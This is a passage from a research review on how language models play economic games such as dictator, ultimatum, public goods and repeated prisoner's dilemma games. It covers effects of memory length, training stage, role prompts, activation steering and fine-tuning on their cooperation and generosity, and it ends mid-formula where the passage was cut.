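Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, placed unconditional givers among language models in 108 sessions of a ten-agent public goods game. In each session, zero, one or two of the agents were simple programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The rest all used the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also varied whether agents saw each other's individual contributions or only the average, and whether they knew that the game would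 last ten rounds. Each agent started with 10 tokens and carried its wealth from round to round, and the marginal per-capita return was 0.3.

Without givers, the agents typically began by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and the share then fell by an estimated 3 percentage points a round. One giver almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point a round. These figures leave out the givers' own contributions, so the other agents did give more. Making individual contributions visible had about the same effect as adding one giver.

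Each agent also predicted what the others would contribute on average. With two givers present, agents underestimated the others more and contributed less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret this as free riding on the givers' generosity. Part of the shortfall may be arithmetic, since the average the agents were predicting included two programs that always gave 100%. An agent that matched the other language models would fall short of that average.

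After the tenth round, the researchers put each agent into a one-shot game with nine strangers, no givers and no record of past contributions. The agent kept only its latest written summary of its beliefs. If the givers had created a disposition that would carry over to other partners and games, agents from generous groups should have given more here. Overall, the number of givers they had played with made no significant difference. The model mattered much more. Gemini remained generous, DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. GPT-4.1 did give more after games with two givers and visible contributions, but that combination occurred in only six sessions, so the result needs replication.

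This is a fair test of whether the cooperation carries over, but the agents had little chance to develop a disposition to cooperate. Playing the game did not change the models' weights, and each agent could take only a short text into the last round. The result fits the view that the agents had been responding to the generosity around them, but it is weak evidence of what training on generous examples would do.

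The mechanisms in CoopEval also worked without changing the models, which defected in the same games when the mechanisms were absent. Such arrangements are therefore useful among selfish agents, but cooperation under them is not evidence of generosity. If a player with the 40% sharing agreement is the dictator in a dictator game, it keeps 60% of every point it takes and gets back only 40% of every point it gives, so it takes everything. The recipient still gets 40% of the points through the agreement, well above the human average of 28%, even though the player chose to give nothing.

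## How language models play without special training

The language models in CoopEval were told to maximise their own points. Other experiments test models as their developers released them, often without giving them a goal beyond the rules of the game. Some of these models give away more than people do, while others defect in almost every round. Including more of the game's history in the prompt can make a model switch from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting.

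### Gifts in the dictator game

A language model loses nothing by giving away imaginary money. Researchers once tried to give OpenAI's models something real to lose by paying them in tokens, the units in which customers buy the company's services. They first checked whether a model picked the largest payment when its choice affected nobody else. They then let it share tokens with a recipient, such as another AI agent, in a series of dictator games. This probably did not solve the problem, since a model has no more use for tokens than for dollars. In the experiments below, the money or points exist only in the prompt.

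In 2026, Petr Parshakov's group at the Higher School of Economics in Perm, Russia, published a comparison of ten American, Chinese and Russian models in the *Journal of the New Economic Association*. The models played the usual dictator game and a version in which the dictator can also take money from the other player. According to the Russian news site Rambler, the models gave 41 to 68% more than people did in the usual game. If people give 28% of the money, that would mean the models gave roughly 39 to 47%, close to an even split. When the models could take money, they did so 29% less often than people and took smaller amounts.

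How generous the models look depends on which people they are compared with. In *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* (Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of gender differences, the group asked five models to divide $10 while playing the part of a described person. The models made 1,000 decisions and gave $3.57 on average as men and $4.18 as women. In the human experiment that the study replicated, men gave $0.82 and women gave $1.60, so the models were about four times as generous as the men and two and a half times as generous as the women. But the models' gifts were only about a quarter to a half larger than the 28% average from Engel's meta-analysis.

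The two studies ranked the models differently. In the ten-model comparison, Qwen was among the most generous, while Grok was among the five models closest to people. In the gender study, Grok-4 was among the most generous and a Qwen model was among the least. The prompts differed, and the versions may have too, so a brand name does not reliably predict how much a model will give.

Both studies also looked at the reasons the models wrote for their decisions. The models tended to give more when those reasons included words such as "fairness" and "equality", and less when they included "rationality". This correlation does not show that a concern for fairness produced the larger gifts, because a model that writes both the reason and the amount may be fitting one to the other. Parshakov told Rambler that models have no preferences or emotions, and that it is more accurate to say that their behaviour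 looks altruistic.

### Offers that a responder can refuse

People offer more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, than they give in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made the same comparison for ten models and found that only five offered more in the ultimatum game. The other five showed no sign of caution about refusal. Four of the ten models were consistently more generous than people and two consistently less. For the remaining four, the comparison depended on how much money was at stake.

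Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied the sum and whether the prompt described the other player as a human or an AI. A Becker Friedman Institute summary of the same title (2026) sorts the results into three patterns. Some models behave like the selfish player of game theory, keeping as much as they can when proposing and accepting almost any offer when responding. Others make fair offers and reject low ones, as people do. In the third pattern, found mostly among proposers, the model gives away considerably more than half.

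An offer above half is hard to explain as caution, because an even split is already safe and offering more only costs the proposer money. Araujo and Uhlig also found that proposers gave up a larger share when the responder was human. A model built to be helpful to people might well behave this way, though the experiment does not show that this is the cause.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma, by developer and generation

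In 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues published experiments with language models in short repeated games. According to the summary in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models could do well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but often failed to forgive a partner that had defected.

Later comparisons have been much larger. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, totalling 826,990 decisions. The prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt stated the number of rounds, listed all earlier moves and gave the two actions neutral labels such as J and F. Models played against each other and against fixed strategies, including tit for tat, grim trigger and constant defection.

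| Developer | Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% |
| Anthropic | Two Haiku models | 39.3% and 39.8% |
| | Four larger models | 69.0% to 71.5% |

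The models behaved much more alike in games of coordination and competition than in games of cooperation. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason. Even so, a developer's models can change a lot in a short time. Google's became more cooperative with each generation, while OpenAI's small models became less so.

Affonso overstates the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models. The paper includes a warning that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. By Affonso's own figures, defection less than doubles, from about 50% to 94%. The factor of 33 comes from dividing the *cooperation* rate of GPT-4o Mini by that of GPT-5 Nano, which is in a smaller size class. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4o Mini.

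The last round is more informative than the average because nobody can punish a defection there. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99 to 100% of first rounds and about 57% of last rounds. People in comparable experiments usually cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, but never cooperated in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

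Gemini's pattern fits a player that cooperates only while it can still gain from its partner's goodwill. Claude's has at least two possible explanations. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction to such decisions. The bargaining results do little to settle the question, because models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when dividing a sum.

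### What reasoning does to cooperation

Many recent models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them this way because it improves performance in mathematics and programming. In 2025, two groups studied how this reasoning affects cooperation.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used three games of cooperation and three of punishment. In the dictator game, the model could give any part of 100 points to a partner who had none. In the prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game, it had to either give up all 100 points or keep them. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Piedrahita and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. According to *The Memory Curse*, Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models can cooperate less than models without explicit reasoning,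 and that they lean towards choices that benefit the individual and harm the group.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that answers at once may choose the friendly-sounding option by default, while a model that works through the payoff table finds that defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. In a repeated game, that calculation leaves out the later rounds. Reasoning that includes them should make even a model that maximizes only its own payoff more cooperative when the game is likely to continue.

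Affonso's data from 2026 do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and the version that reasons before answering cooperated 26.5%. With at most 616 trials per model, that gap could easily be chance. OpenAI's lowest scores came from GPT-5 Mini and Nano, which are reasoning models, but GPT-4.1 Nano, which is not, had already fallen to 15%. These results don't refute the 2025 papers, because Affonso's prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, while theirs included single decisions, where there is no strategic reason to cooperate. But they do suggest that how a developer trains a model matters more than whether the model reasons.

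### The memory curse

In a repeated game, a model has access only to the past rounds in its prompt, so researchers can set the length of its memory exactly. Liu and colleagues varied it from no rounds to the last 80. They tested seven models with freely available weights in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers instructed the models to aim for a high long-run total and to reason before choosing, and gave the probability of another round as 99%.

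Under such conditions, a player who always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner in the standard prisoner's dilemma would earn an expected 300 points, while one who always defects would earn an expected 104. In theory, a player also should not do worse when it can see more of the past, because it can ignore the extra information.

The models did do worse. With no history at all, most of them tended to defect, and cooperation in the public goods and trust games was close to zero. Where memory mattered, cooperation was usually highest when the models could see five rounds or fewer, and it then declined as the visible history grew. Some of the largest declines were these:

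| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse. They found it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however long the history was. The exact count is a little uncertain because the paper lists Mistral-7B among the steady cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but later says it showed the curse in all four games.

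A longer history probably makes it harder for models to return to cooperation because old defections stay in the prompt. If the prompt shows only the last two rounds, two cooperative rounds in a row remove every earlier defection, whereas a prompt that shows the last 80 requires 80. Each retaliation also adds another defection to the record, and a model that predicts text tends to continue the pattern in its prompt. A short history therefore partly serves the same purpose as deliberate forgiveness in generous tit for tat.

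To test whether the length of the prompt caused the drop in cooperation, the researchers kept the length the same but replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the content of the history mattered, not just its length. When they removed the instruction to reason before choosing, cooperation generally declined more slowly as the history grew, which suggests that reasoning about a bad record worsens the decline.

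The kind of reasoning also seems to matter. With 80 rounds visible, the models' written reasoning contained more forward-looking language in the ten stable combinations than in the others. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, including the three it had not trained on.

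The researchers selected the training examples by their style of reasoning, not by the action chosen, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation anyway. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate as much as it learned to look ahead. It did not just memorise an action label, because what it learned transferred to games with different labels, but it may still have learned a broader habit of choosing the cooperative option.

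### Where in training the curse appears

All of those models had been through post-training. In *CoopShift*, much the same team (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) then asked which stage of training produces the curse. They used seven families of small models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The base version had only learned to predict text. The fine-tuned version had also trained on example replies. The third version, which the researchers call "aligned", had trained further on preferences or rewards.

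Copies of each of the 21 versions played one another for 200 rounds in seven games and could see either the last two or the last 40 rounds. The researchers also varied the payoffs, for 84 settings in all. In the six games where players chose between a cooperative and an uncooperative action, seeing 40 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the fine-tuned models and 10.9 in the aligned models. Cooperation fell in every fine-tuned and aligned model but rose in five of the seven base models.

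Most of the change appears once a model has learned from example replies. The further drop of 2.8 points at the last stage is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Post-training also lowered the overall level of cooperation. These are averages over the four main payoff levels in five of the games, with 40 rounds visible:

| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 58% | 38% | 37% |
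| Shared resource that players can overuse | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Paying a cost to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| One volunteer is enough to benefit everyone | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joint project that needs enough contributors | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The third game gives only weak evidence that raw text predictors are kind and that assistant training makes them less so. The base models cooperated 54% of the time both when the benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost and when it was only 1.1 times the cost. A program that chose at random would behave in much the same way, and it would not react to a long history either. Liu and colleagues reply that some base models do respond to history, with declines of 6 and 7.6 points in two families. Random choice also doesn't explain the base models' high rates in the last two games. Even so, part of what post-training adds may be the ability to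 respond to the game at all. The fine-tuned and aligned models cut their cooperation more sharply as the benefit fell relative to the cost, much as a player who understood the payoffs would.

In a one-shot public goods game, the aligned models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned models, but over 200 rounds with the longer history, they contributed 0.8 points less often. Testing only the one-shot game would therefore give the misleading impression that the last stage of training had made the models more cooperative.

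In a separate test, the researchers gave models invented records of past play and asked for one decision. In some prompts, they described the round as the last. In others, they gave a 99% chance of another round, in which later players would see the move, and told the model to maximise its long-run points. This made almost no difference in the public goods game, where models contributed in 73.7% of decisions in the last round and 73.2% otherwise, but in the shared-resource game, restraint rose from 44% to 59% when the game was likely to continue.

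The models also responded to past rounds when a purely selfish player would have ignored them. Even when the prompt said that the round was the last, seeing real records of earlier rounds lowered contributions by 16 points in the fine-tuned models and 12 in the aligned models, though the effect varied widely between model families. Both a conditional cooperator and a model that merely continues a pattern would respond this way.

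These models are all small, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Post-training probably does not always have the same effect, since the most cooperative models in Affonso's comparison of larger commercial models were also fully trained assistants. Within one CoopShift family, a later round of reinforcement learning for following instructions raised cooperation again, but the stronger reaction to long histories remained.

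### Possible explanations

The Becker Friedman Institute suggests that models that make fair offers and refuse low ones may be imitating the people whose writing they learned from. This explanation fits the offers of 40 to 50% that Affonso found Anthropic's models made in the ultimatum game. It fits less well with dictator gifts far above the human average, or with proposers who give away more than half. Models may imitate what people write about sharing more closely than what people do with their own money. Polachek and colleagues found that asking for "human-like" decisions generally raised ultimatum offers, as one would expect if human text portrays people as more generous than the models are by default.

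Imitation also cannot explain why cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 71.5% among models that all learned from vast amounts of human text. The later training that turns models into assistants is a plausible explanation. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues distinguish between tendencies that developers instil deliberately, such as helpfulness and politeness, and those that models absorb from text unintentionally. A model trained to be helpful could easily give large gifts. Affonso attributes the differences between developers' models to training, but developers also use different texts and networks, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of assistant training. *CoopShift* comes closer because it follows the same model families from stage to stage. It found that assistant training made repeated play less cooperative, so such training can either raise or lower cooperation.

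A model may also recognise the game from its well-known payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even when researchers remove the name and relabel the actions. It is hard to predict how recognition would affect its play, because textbooks describe defection as the dominant choice in a single round but also praise tit for tat. Gemini's sudden defection in round ten could have come from a textbook or from working out the payoffs afresh. Varying the payoffs helps to distinguish these explanations. The trained models in *CoopShift* adjusted to costs and benefits that no textbook lists, so at least some of their behaviour depends on the numbers in the prompt.

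The remaining possible explanation is calculation. It fits the behavior of the Gemini 3 models and the five models that offered more when a responder could refuse, but not Claude's cooperation in the last round or the models that contribute equally often whether or not a public goods game will continue.

A collective-risk dilemma is a sharper test, because a selfish player's best contribution depends on what the others give. Suppose six players have 40 points each. If they contribute 120 points in total, everyone keeps what is left, and if they fall short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. When the other five have given 100, a selfish player should add the missing 20, since it then keeps 20 points for certain instead of an average of 4. It should add nothing when they have given 120, because the target is already met, or when they have given only 60, because it cannot close the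 gap. A model that gives 20 points in all three cases is cooperating out of habit, even though a selfish player would also give 20 in the first case. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applies this idea to language models by pairing them with fixed partners, so that the best reply can be worked out exactly.

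## Changing a language model's giving through prompts and internal activity

Language models differ in how much they give, but researchers can change how much a model gives without retraining it. The simplest way is to add an instruction to the prompt. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also alter its internal activity while it produces an answer.

### Giving the model a role

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) tested role instructions on three 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Before each game, they told the model that it was an altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish character, using three descriptions for each type. The altruists included a "selfless philanthropist" and a social worker, and the competitive characters included a "ruthless equities trader". For comparison, the model also played with a neutral description or none.

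Details unrelated to the game can also change a model's answers. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns that responses may depend too much on specific wordings or even punctuation. To account for this, Phelps and Russell randomly varied such details, including capitalization, the names of the two actions and their order in the prompt.

In the dictator game, the model could give up to four dollars. The prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, and the partner always cooperated, always defected or played tit for tat.

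| Role | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The roles clearly changed how much the model gave in the dictator game, although the altruistic characters did not give significantly more than the cooperative ones. Most gifts were either nothing or two dollars, so even when playing a selfless philanthropist, the model usually gave only half. All the dictator prompts stated that the object was to earn money for oneself, which contradicts the altruistic role and may have lowered giving in the control group too.

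In the prisoner's dilemma, Phelps and Russell expected altruistic characters to cooperate whatever the partner did, but only the newest version of the model came close. A selfish player should defect on a partner who always cooperates, since that partner never retaliates, but in the two older versions, selfish characters cooperated more with such partners than with constant defectors. Cooperative characters treated a tit-for-tat player that opened with a defection much like a constant defector, although it would have returned their cooperation in the next round. The roles changed how often the model cooperated, but it often failed to work out what its role implied against a particular partner.

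### Describing a person instead

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) gave models an identity without telling them how to behave. Ten models each played 10,000 dictator games. Each prompt assigned a random age, sex, education, income and occupation, among other details, and one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. Ma also varied the situation, for example whether the dictator would meet the recipient afterwards and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it.

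Most of the models gave either nothing or half. Ma then compared the effect of each detail with the direction expected from human studies, which was clear for 12 of the 14 factors. The largest Llama 3.1 model matched ten of them. GPT-4o matched only two, both about the situation. It gave more to strangers it would meet later and less when it could also take money. No demographic or personality detail changed its gifts significantly, even with 9,561 valid games. Other models responded to personas inconsistently. Introverts gave less than extraverts in the largest Llama model, as expected, but more in the next largest.

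A low match with human data is not necessarily a fault. Ma points out that developers try to remove stereotypes from their models, so a model that gives the same amount whether it plays a man or a woman may show that they succeeded. For someone who wants to control giving, though, a biography is a weak instruction. Phelps and Russell's characters worked better, probably because their descriptions already included how to play. Their equities trader, for instance, "prioritizes personal gain".

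More detailed personalities may work better. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) gave models profiles of 6 or 21 traits in the ultimatum game. Responders moved from pure self-interest towards the human concern for fairness, but results for proposers were mixed. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) adjusts the strength of a trait, such as honesty-humility, by blending prompts for its two extremes. The researchers compared the trait's strength with the gifts in a dictator game.

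### From one word to 2,048 features

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, investigated what happens inside a model when an instruction changes its answer, which none of the experiments above reveals. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights.

In the neutral prompt, the researchers told the model it was a decision maker and asked how much of 100 dollars it would give another player. The model had to answer with a whole number. Two other prompts differed only in calling it a "generous" or "selfish" decision maker. To measure giving, the researchers took the model's ten most likely next tokens (words or fragments of words), kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability.

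The model gave 46.4% with the neutral prompt, 49.1% when told to play as a generous player and 22.1% when told to play as a selfish one. The generous prompt raised giving by less than 3 percentage points, while the selfish prompt lowered it by about 24, so the contrast between them mostly reflects how the model responds to the selfish prompt.

Llama passes each token of a prompt through 32 layers, and each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Many signals overlap in this list, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. To separate the signals, Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction, or fixed pattern across the 4,096 numbers, and its activation measures how strongly that pattern is present. The layers' dictionaries together contain about 8.4 million features.

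The researchers then looked for the features that best captured the difference between the two prompts. At the end of the prompt, they subtracted the selfish list from the generous list in each layer to get a difference δ. They scored each feature by how far δ points in the feature's direction d:

score = δ · d.

If the lists had only two numbers and δ were (3, −1), a feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) would score 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. A positive score means the generous prompt moves the model's activity in the feature's direction, and a negative score means the selfish prompt does.

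Because some features might respond only to one phrasing, the researchers repeated the procedure with eight more pairs of prompts, which changed the sum of money, the wording of the task or the adjectives. For each pair, they shortlisted the active features with the strongest scores, up to 1,000 per layer. They kept a feature only if it made the shortlist for all nine pairs and its score always had the same sign. Of these, they selected the 2,048 with the strongest average scores. The selected features were concentrated in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

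### Swapping features between prompts

A feature can differ between the two prompts without affecting the gift, so Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to find out which features matter. They ran the selfish prompt but overwrote the activations of chosen features with the values from the generous prompt, leaving everything else unchanged. They also did the reverse. Swapping all 2,048 features moved the gifts strongly towards those of the other prompt.

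The researchers also sorted the features by the other tasks that activated them. They classed 327 as relatively more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions, and 328 as relatively more active on arithmetic and other multi-step reasoning. Swapping only these 655 had nearly the full effect, while swapping the remaining 1,393 changed little. Giving the reasoning features their selfish values under the generous prompt lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the other group and 0.6 for an equally large random set of unclassified features.

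Each feature also makes certain output words more likely. Swapping features that promoted words such as "split" and "equal", or "zero" and "minimal", substantially changed how much the model gave. Swapping features that promoted emotional words such as "sad" or "hate" had little effect, although these features also differed between the prompts. Without the swaps, a researcher could easily have concluded from that difference that the model gave money to avoid feeling bad.

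Zhang and colleagues labeled the features using a list of keywords that counts "50" and "half" as signs of fairness and "0" and "low" as signs of self-interest. When the answer is a number from 0 to 100, a feature that promotes "50" may help the model write down its answer without being the reason it chose that answer, so the fairness label could be misleading.

### Steering without a role

Patching requires a second prompt to copy values from. To change giving under the neutral prompt, the researchers combined the 655 classified features into a steering vector, a direction that they add to the model's activity while it responds. In each layer, the vector is

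f = Σ (generous activation − selfish activation) × d,

where the sum runs over the classified features in that layer. If h is the layer's usual list of numbers, the steered list is

h′ = h + αf.

A positive α pushes the model towards its generous state, and a negative α pushes it towards its selfish one. In the dictator game, the model's gifts moved towards an even split as α rose and towards zero as α fell.

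The researchers then applied the same vector to other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% at α = 1 and 2.8% at α = −1. Positive steering also increased contributions to a public good, offers in the ultimatum game, and gifts in dictator games where each dollar given was worth $0.25 or $4 to the recipient. Negative steering reduced all of them.

To check whether the vector simply pushes every numerical answer up or down, Zhang and colleagues ran a placebo test on three puzzles that involve no other player. In one, the model has to work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost 12 dollars together and the bat costs 10 dollars more than the ball. Steering had a negligible effect on the answers to all three. This makes a general shift unlikely, but the test is not very demanding. The puzzle answers may have been harder to move than a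 division of 100 dollars, because only the puzzles have a correct answer.

### A vector built from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered a different small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights. They derived their vector from the model's responses to 50 moral dilemmas, about matters such as charity and helping coworkers, rather than from a game. They wrote five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest, and had the model respond to the dilemmas under each kind. They then calculated the average difference in layer 20 activity between the altruistic and the self-interested responses, without separating the activity into features.

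Adding three times this vector raised the average gift in the dictator game from 15 to 55 dollars out of 100. In its explanations, the model used the word "utility" about 1.5 times per response under strong negative steering, but under strong positive steering it almost never used the word and wrote about kindness instead.

Steering against altruism worked poorly. Subtracting up to twice the vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more increased its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in the model's activity. The amount each model gave without steering probably matters too. Qwen gave only 15 dollars, which left little room for a decrease, while Llama gave 46 and had more room to fall than to rise towards an even split.

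Strong steering in either direction also damaged the text. The answers became less varied, the reasoning sometimes contradicted the final choice, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Very large gifts or refusals at extreme settings may therefore be signs that the model was malfunctioning.

Even before the text breaks down, generous language does not reliably indicate generous choices. In one game, the model decided how much to pay a player it had caused to lose 100 dollars. When Sun and Zhang added five times the altruism vector, another language model's ratings of the steered model's altruism tripled, but the payment rose by only half. They also built a forgiveness vector and tested it in a trust game with a partner who had previously kept everything. The steered model wrote more about rebuilding trust but sent less money, because it now recommended small, cautious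 steps.

### What transfer between games shows

When a vector from the dictator game also changes trust-game investments, this suggests that the model uses some of the same internal activity in both games, but it does not show that this activity represents concern for the other player.

The ultimatum game gives a reason to doubt that positive steering made Llama more generous. Steering raised both the amount Llama offered as proposer and the minimum it would accept as responder. A generous responder would accept a low offer, since refusing it costs both players money. The higher minimum fits a norm of equal division better than generosity.

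Equal division does not obviously explain the trust game, however. If the trustee returned nothing, an investor would have to send 25 dollars to leave both players with 75. The steered model sent 43, which would leave it with 57 and the trustee with 130. This larger amount might reflect an expectation that the trustee would return a fair share. But the vector might also push answers towards the middle of the range, which would explain both results without any social motive. In all of these games, a larger number meant a larger gift, investment, contribution or demand. Asking the model how much to *keep* would help separate the explanations, because greater generosity should then lower the number.

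Sun and Zhang's results are harder to explain as a pull towards certain numbers. Their vector came from written responses to moral dilemmas, and it also made the model cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma, a choice between two actions. This is better evidence that something inside the model causes prosocial choices across different situations, at least in Qwen.

That cause could still involve beliefs about other players. Sun and Zhang built vectors for how altruistic or forgiving the model expected others to be. These overlapped only partly with the vectors for the model's own behaviour and changed its predictions more. Trust-game investments reflect both goodwill and expected returns, and Zhang and colleagues' games do not separate the two.

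Both studies begin with instructions to be generous or selfish. They therefore identify activity that can change how much a model gives, and patching shows that some of this activity carries the effect of the instruction. Neither result shows that the same activity makes Llama give 46% without such instructions.

The two studies' agreement is encouraging, but neither replicates the other, because each tested one small model with a different method and different prompts. Larger models may represent these choices differently. Llama had to answer with a number straight away, and a reasoning model that first writes out a long argument might end up making a different choice despite the steering. Neither study tested whether a steered agent keeps giving to a partner who exploits it over many rounds. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so its direct effect on the model's activity lasts only while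 someone keeps adding the vector.

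## Training language models on moral choices and moral rewards

Unlike prompting and steering, fine-tuning trains an existing model further and changes its weights, so the new behaviour can persist under an ordinary prompt. Researchers have fine-tuned models on choices calculated from an economic theory and with rewards based on moral philosophy. They have also trained simpler algorithms on real people's decisions.

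A trained model may have learned an aim, such as getting good outcomes for both players, that it applies to each new game. Or it may have learned a pattern of answers, such as always picking the option rewarded in training. Both lead to the same choices in the training game, but they lead to different choices when new payoffs change which option best serves the aim.

### Acting as if everyone did the same

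In 2013, the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described a player called *homo moralis*, who partly follows Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one would want everyone to follow. Its utility is

(1 − k) × own payoff + k × own payoff if the other player acted the same way,

where k is the weight on the moral question. At k = 0, the player is selfish. At k = 0.5, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 looks like this:

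| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |

The two actions are equally good against a cooperator, but cooperating is better against a defector, so the agent cooperates if it has any doubt that its partner will. Above k = 0.5, it always prefers to cooperate, which makes it as exploitable as a benevolent agent with a high w.

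But the formula does not include the partner's payoff, which matters in the dictator game. Suppose each player is equally likely to be the dictator. If everyone gave away a share x, a player would get 1 − x half the time and x the other half, which averages one half for any x. The moral term is therefore the same whatever the player gives, while the selfish term is highest when the player gives nothing, so *homo moralis* gives nothing at any k below 1. It would give everything if each dollar given were worth more than 1/k dollars to the recipient, or more than two dollars at k = 0.5.

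### Four hundred worked examples

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to play as *homo moralis* with k = 0.5 and another to play selfishly. The game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. An agent is equally likely to have either role, so its strategy specifies what to do when moving first, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects.

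The researchers generated 400 sets of payoffs for each copy and calculated the best strategy for each. They assumed the other player behaves like the participants in a human experiment, cooperating 33% of the time when moving first, 28% when the first mover has cooperated and 11% when the first mover has defected. With payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34, for example, a selfish first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting. It should therefore cooperate when moving first, though it should always defect when moving second.

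Each training example contained the agent's principles, the game, the worked calculation and the answer. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusted the model's weights to make the calculation and answer more probable. In four fifths of the examples, the agent's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as a pure altruist or an inequity-averse player.

The table shows how often each player chose the friendlier action, averaged over six sets of payoffs per game. The trust and ultimatum games were simplified to two options per decision.

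| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after a cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after a defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
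| Accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, but it was sensitive to wording. It cooperated after a defection 2% of the time with the researchers' adapted instructions and 95% of the time with the instructions given to the human participants. Even when prompted to be purely self-interested, it rewarded cooperation every time. Fine-tuning on examples stopped this behavior.

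Whether the moral copy learned the formula is harder to tell, because GPT-4o already cooperated. The useful cases are those where *homo moralis* should defect. At k = 0.5, a second mover who would itself cooperate when moving first should defect on a cooperator if

p × (T − R) > 2R − T − S,

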